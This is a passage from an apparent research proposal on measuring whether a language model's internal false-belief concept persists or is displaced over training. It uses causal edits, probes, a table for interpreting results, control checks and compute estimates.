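Suppose the model gives "drawer" 0.9 and "pocket" 0.1 when Mira doesn't see the move, and the reverse when she does. If the edit lowers "drawer" to 0.25 and raises "pocket" to 0.75, *U* is 0.75. Edits along random directions should give a *U* of about zero. The researchers would leave out checkpoints where the two versions get nearly the same answer, because *U* means little there.

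| Course of training after *U* first becomes high | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Answers, probe and *U* all stay high | The concept lasts, which counts against the claim |
| Answers stay right or improve, while the refitted probe and *U* fall | Displacement, which counts for the claim |
| *U* falls for actions but stays high for thoughts | The model keeps the concept for describing people but predicts them another way |
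| Answers, probe and *U* all fall | Forgetting without a better replacement |

If *U* became high only late in the run, that would be evidence against the idea that belief is an early approximation that takes little compute. If *U* never became high, the experiment couldn't test for loss.

A fall in *U* could also mean that the concept had spread over several directions. The researchers could check for this by swapping larger and larger groups of directions between the two versions, and by repeating the work on the 7-billion-weight model. They should also delete the belief direction from one checkpoint to make sure that their tests detect the loss. All of this takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, or a few days on one modern graphics processor, with 600,000 tokens of stories, edits at 40 depths and 30 checkpoints.

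The stories should include some that are rare in ordinary writing, such as Mira watching Tom through a doorbell camera whose clock is an hour slow. People can still work out what she believes, so researchers can check the answers. Suppose *U* fell, and the later model still beat the reference on ordinary stories but did worse on the rare ones. Researchers would then be seeing the kind of failure dxu described.
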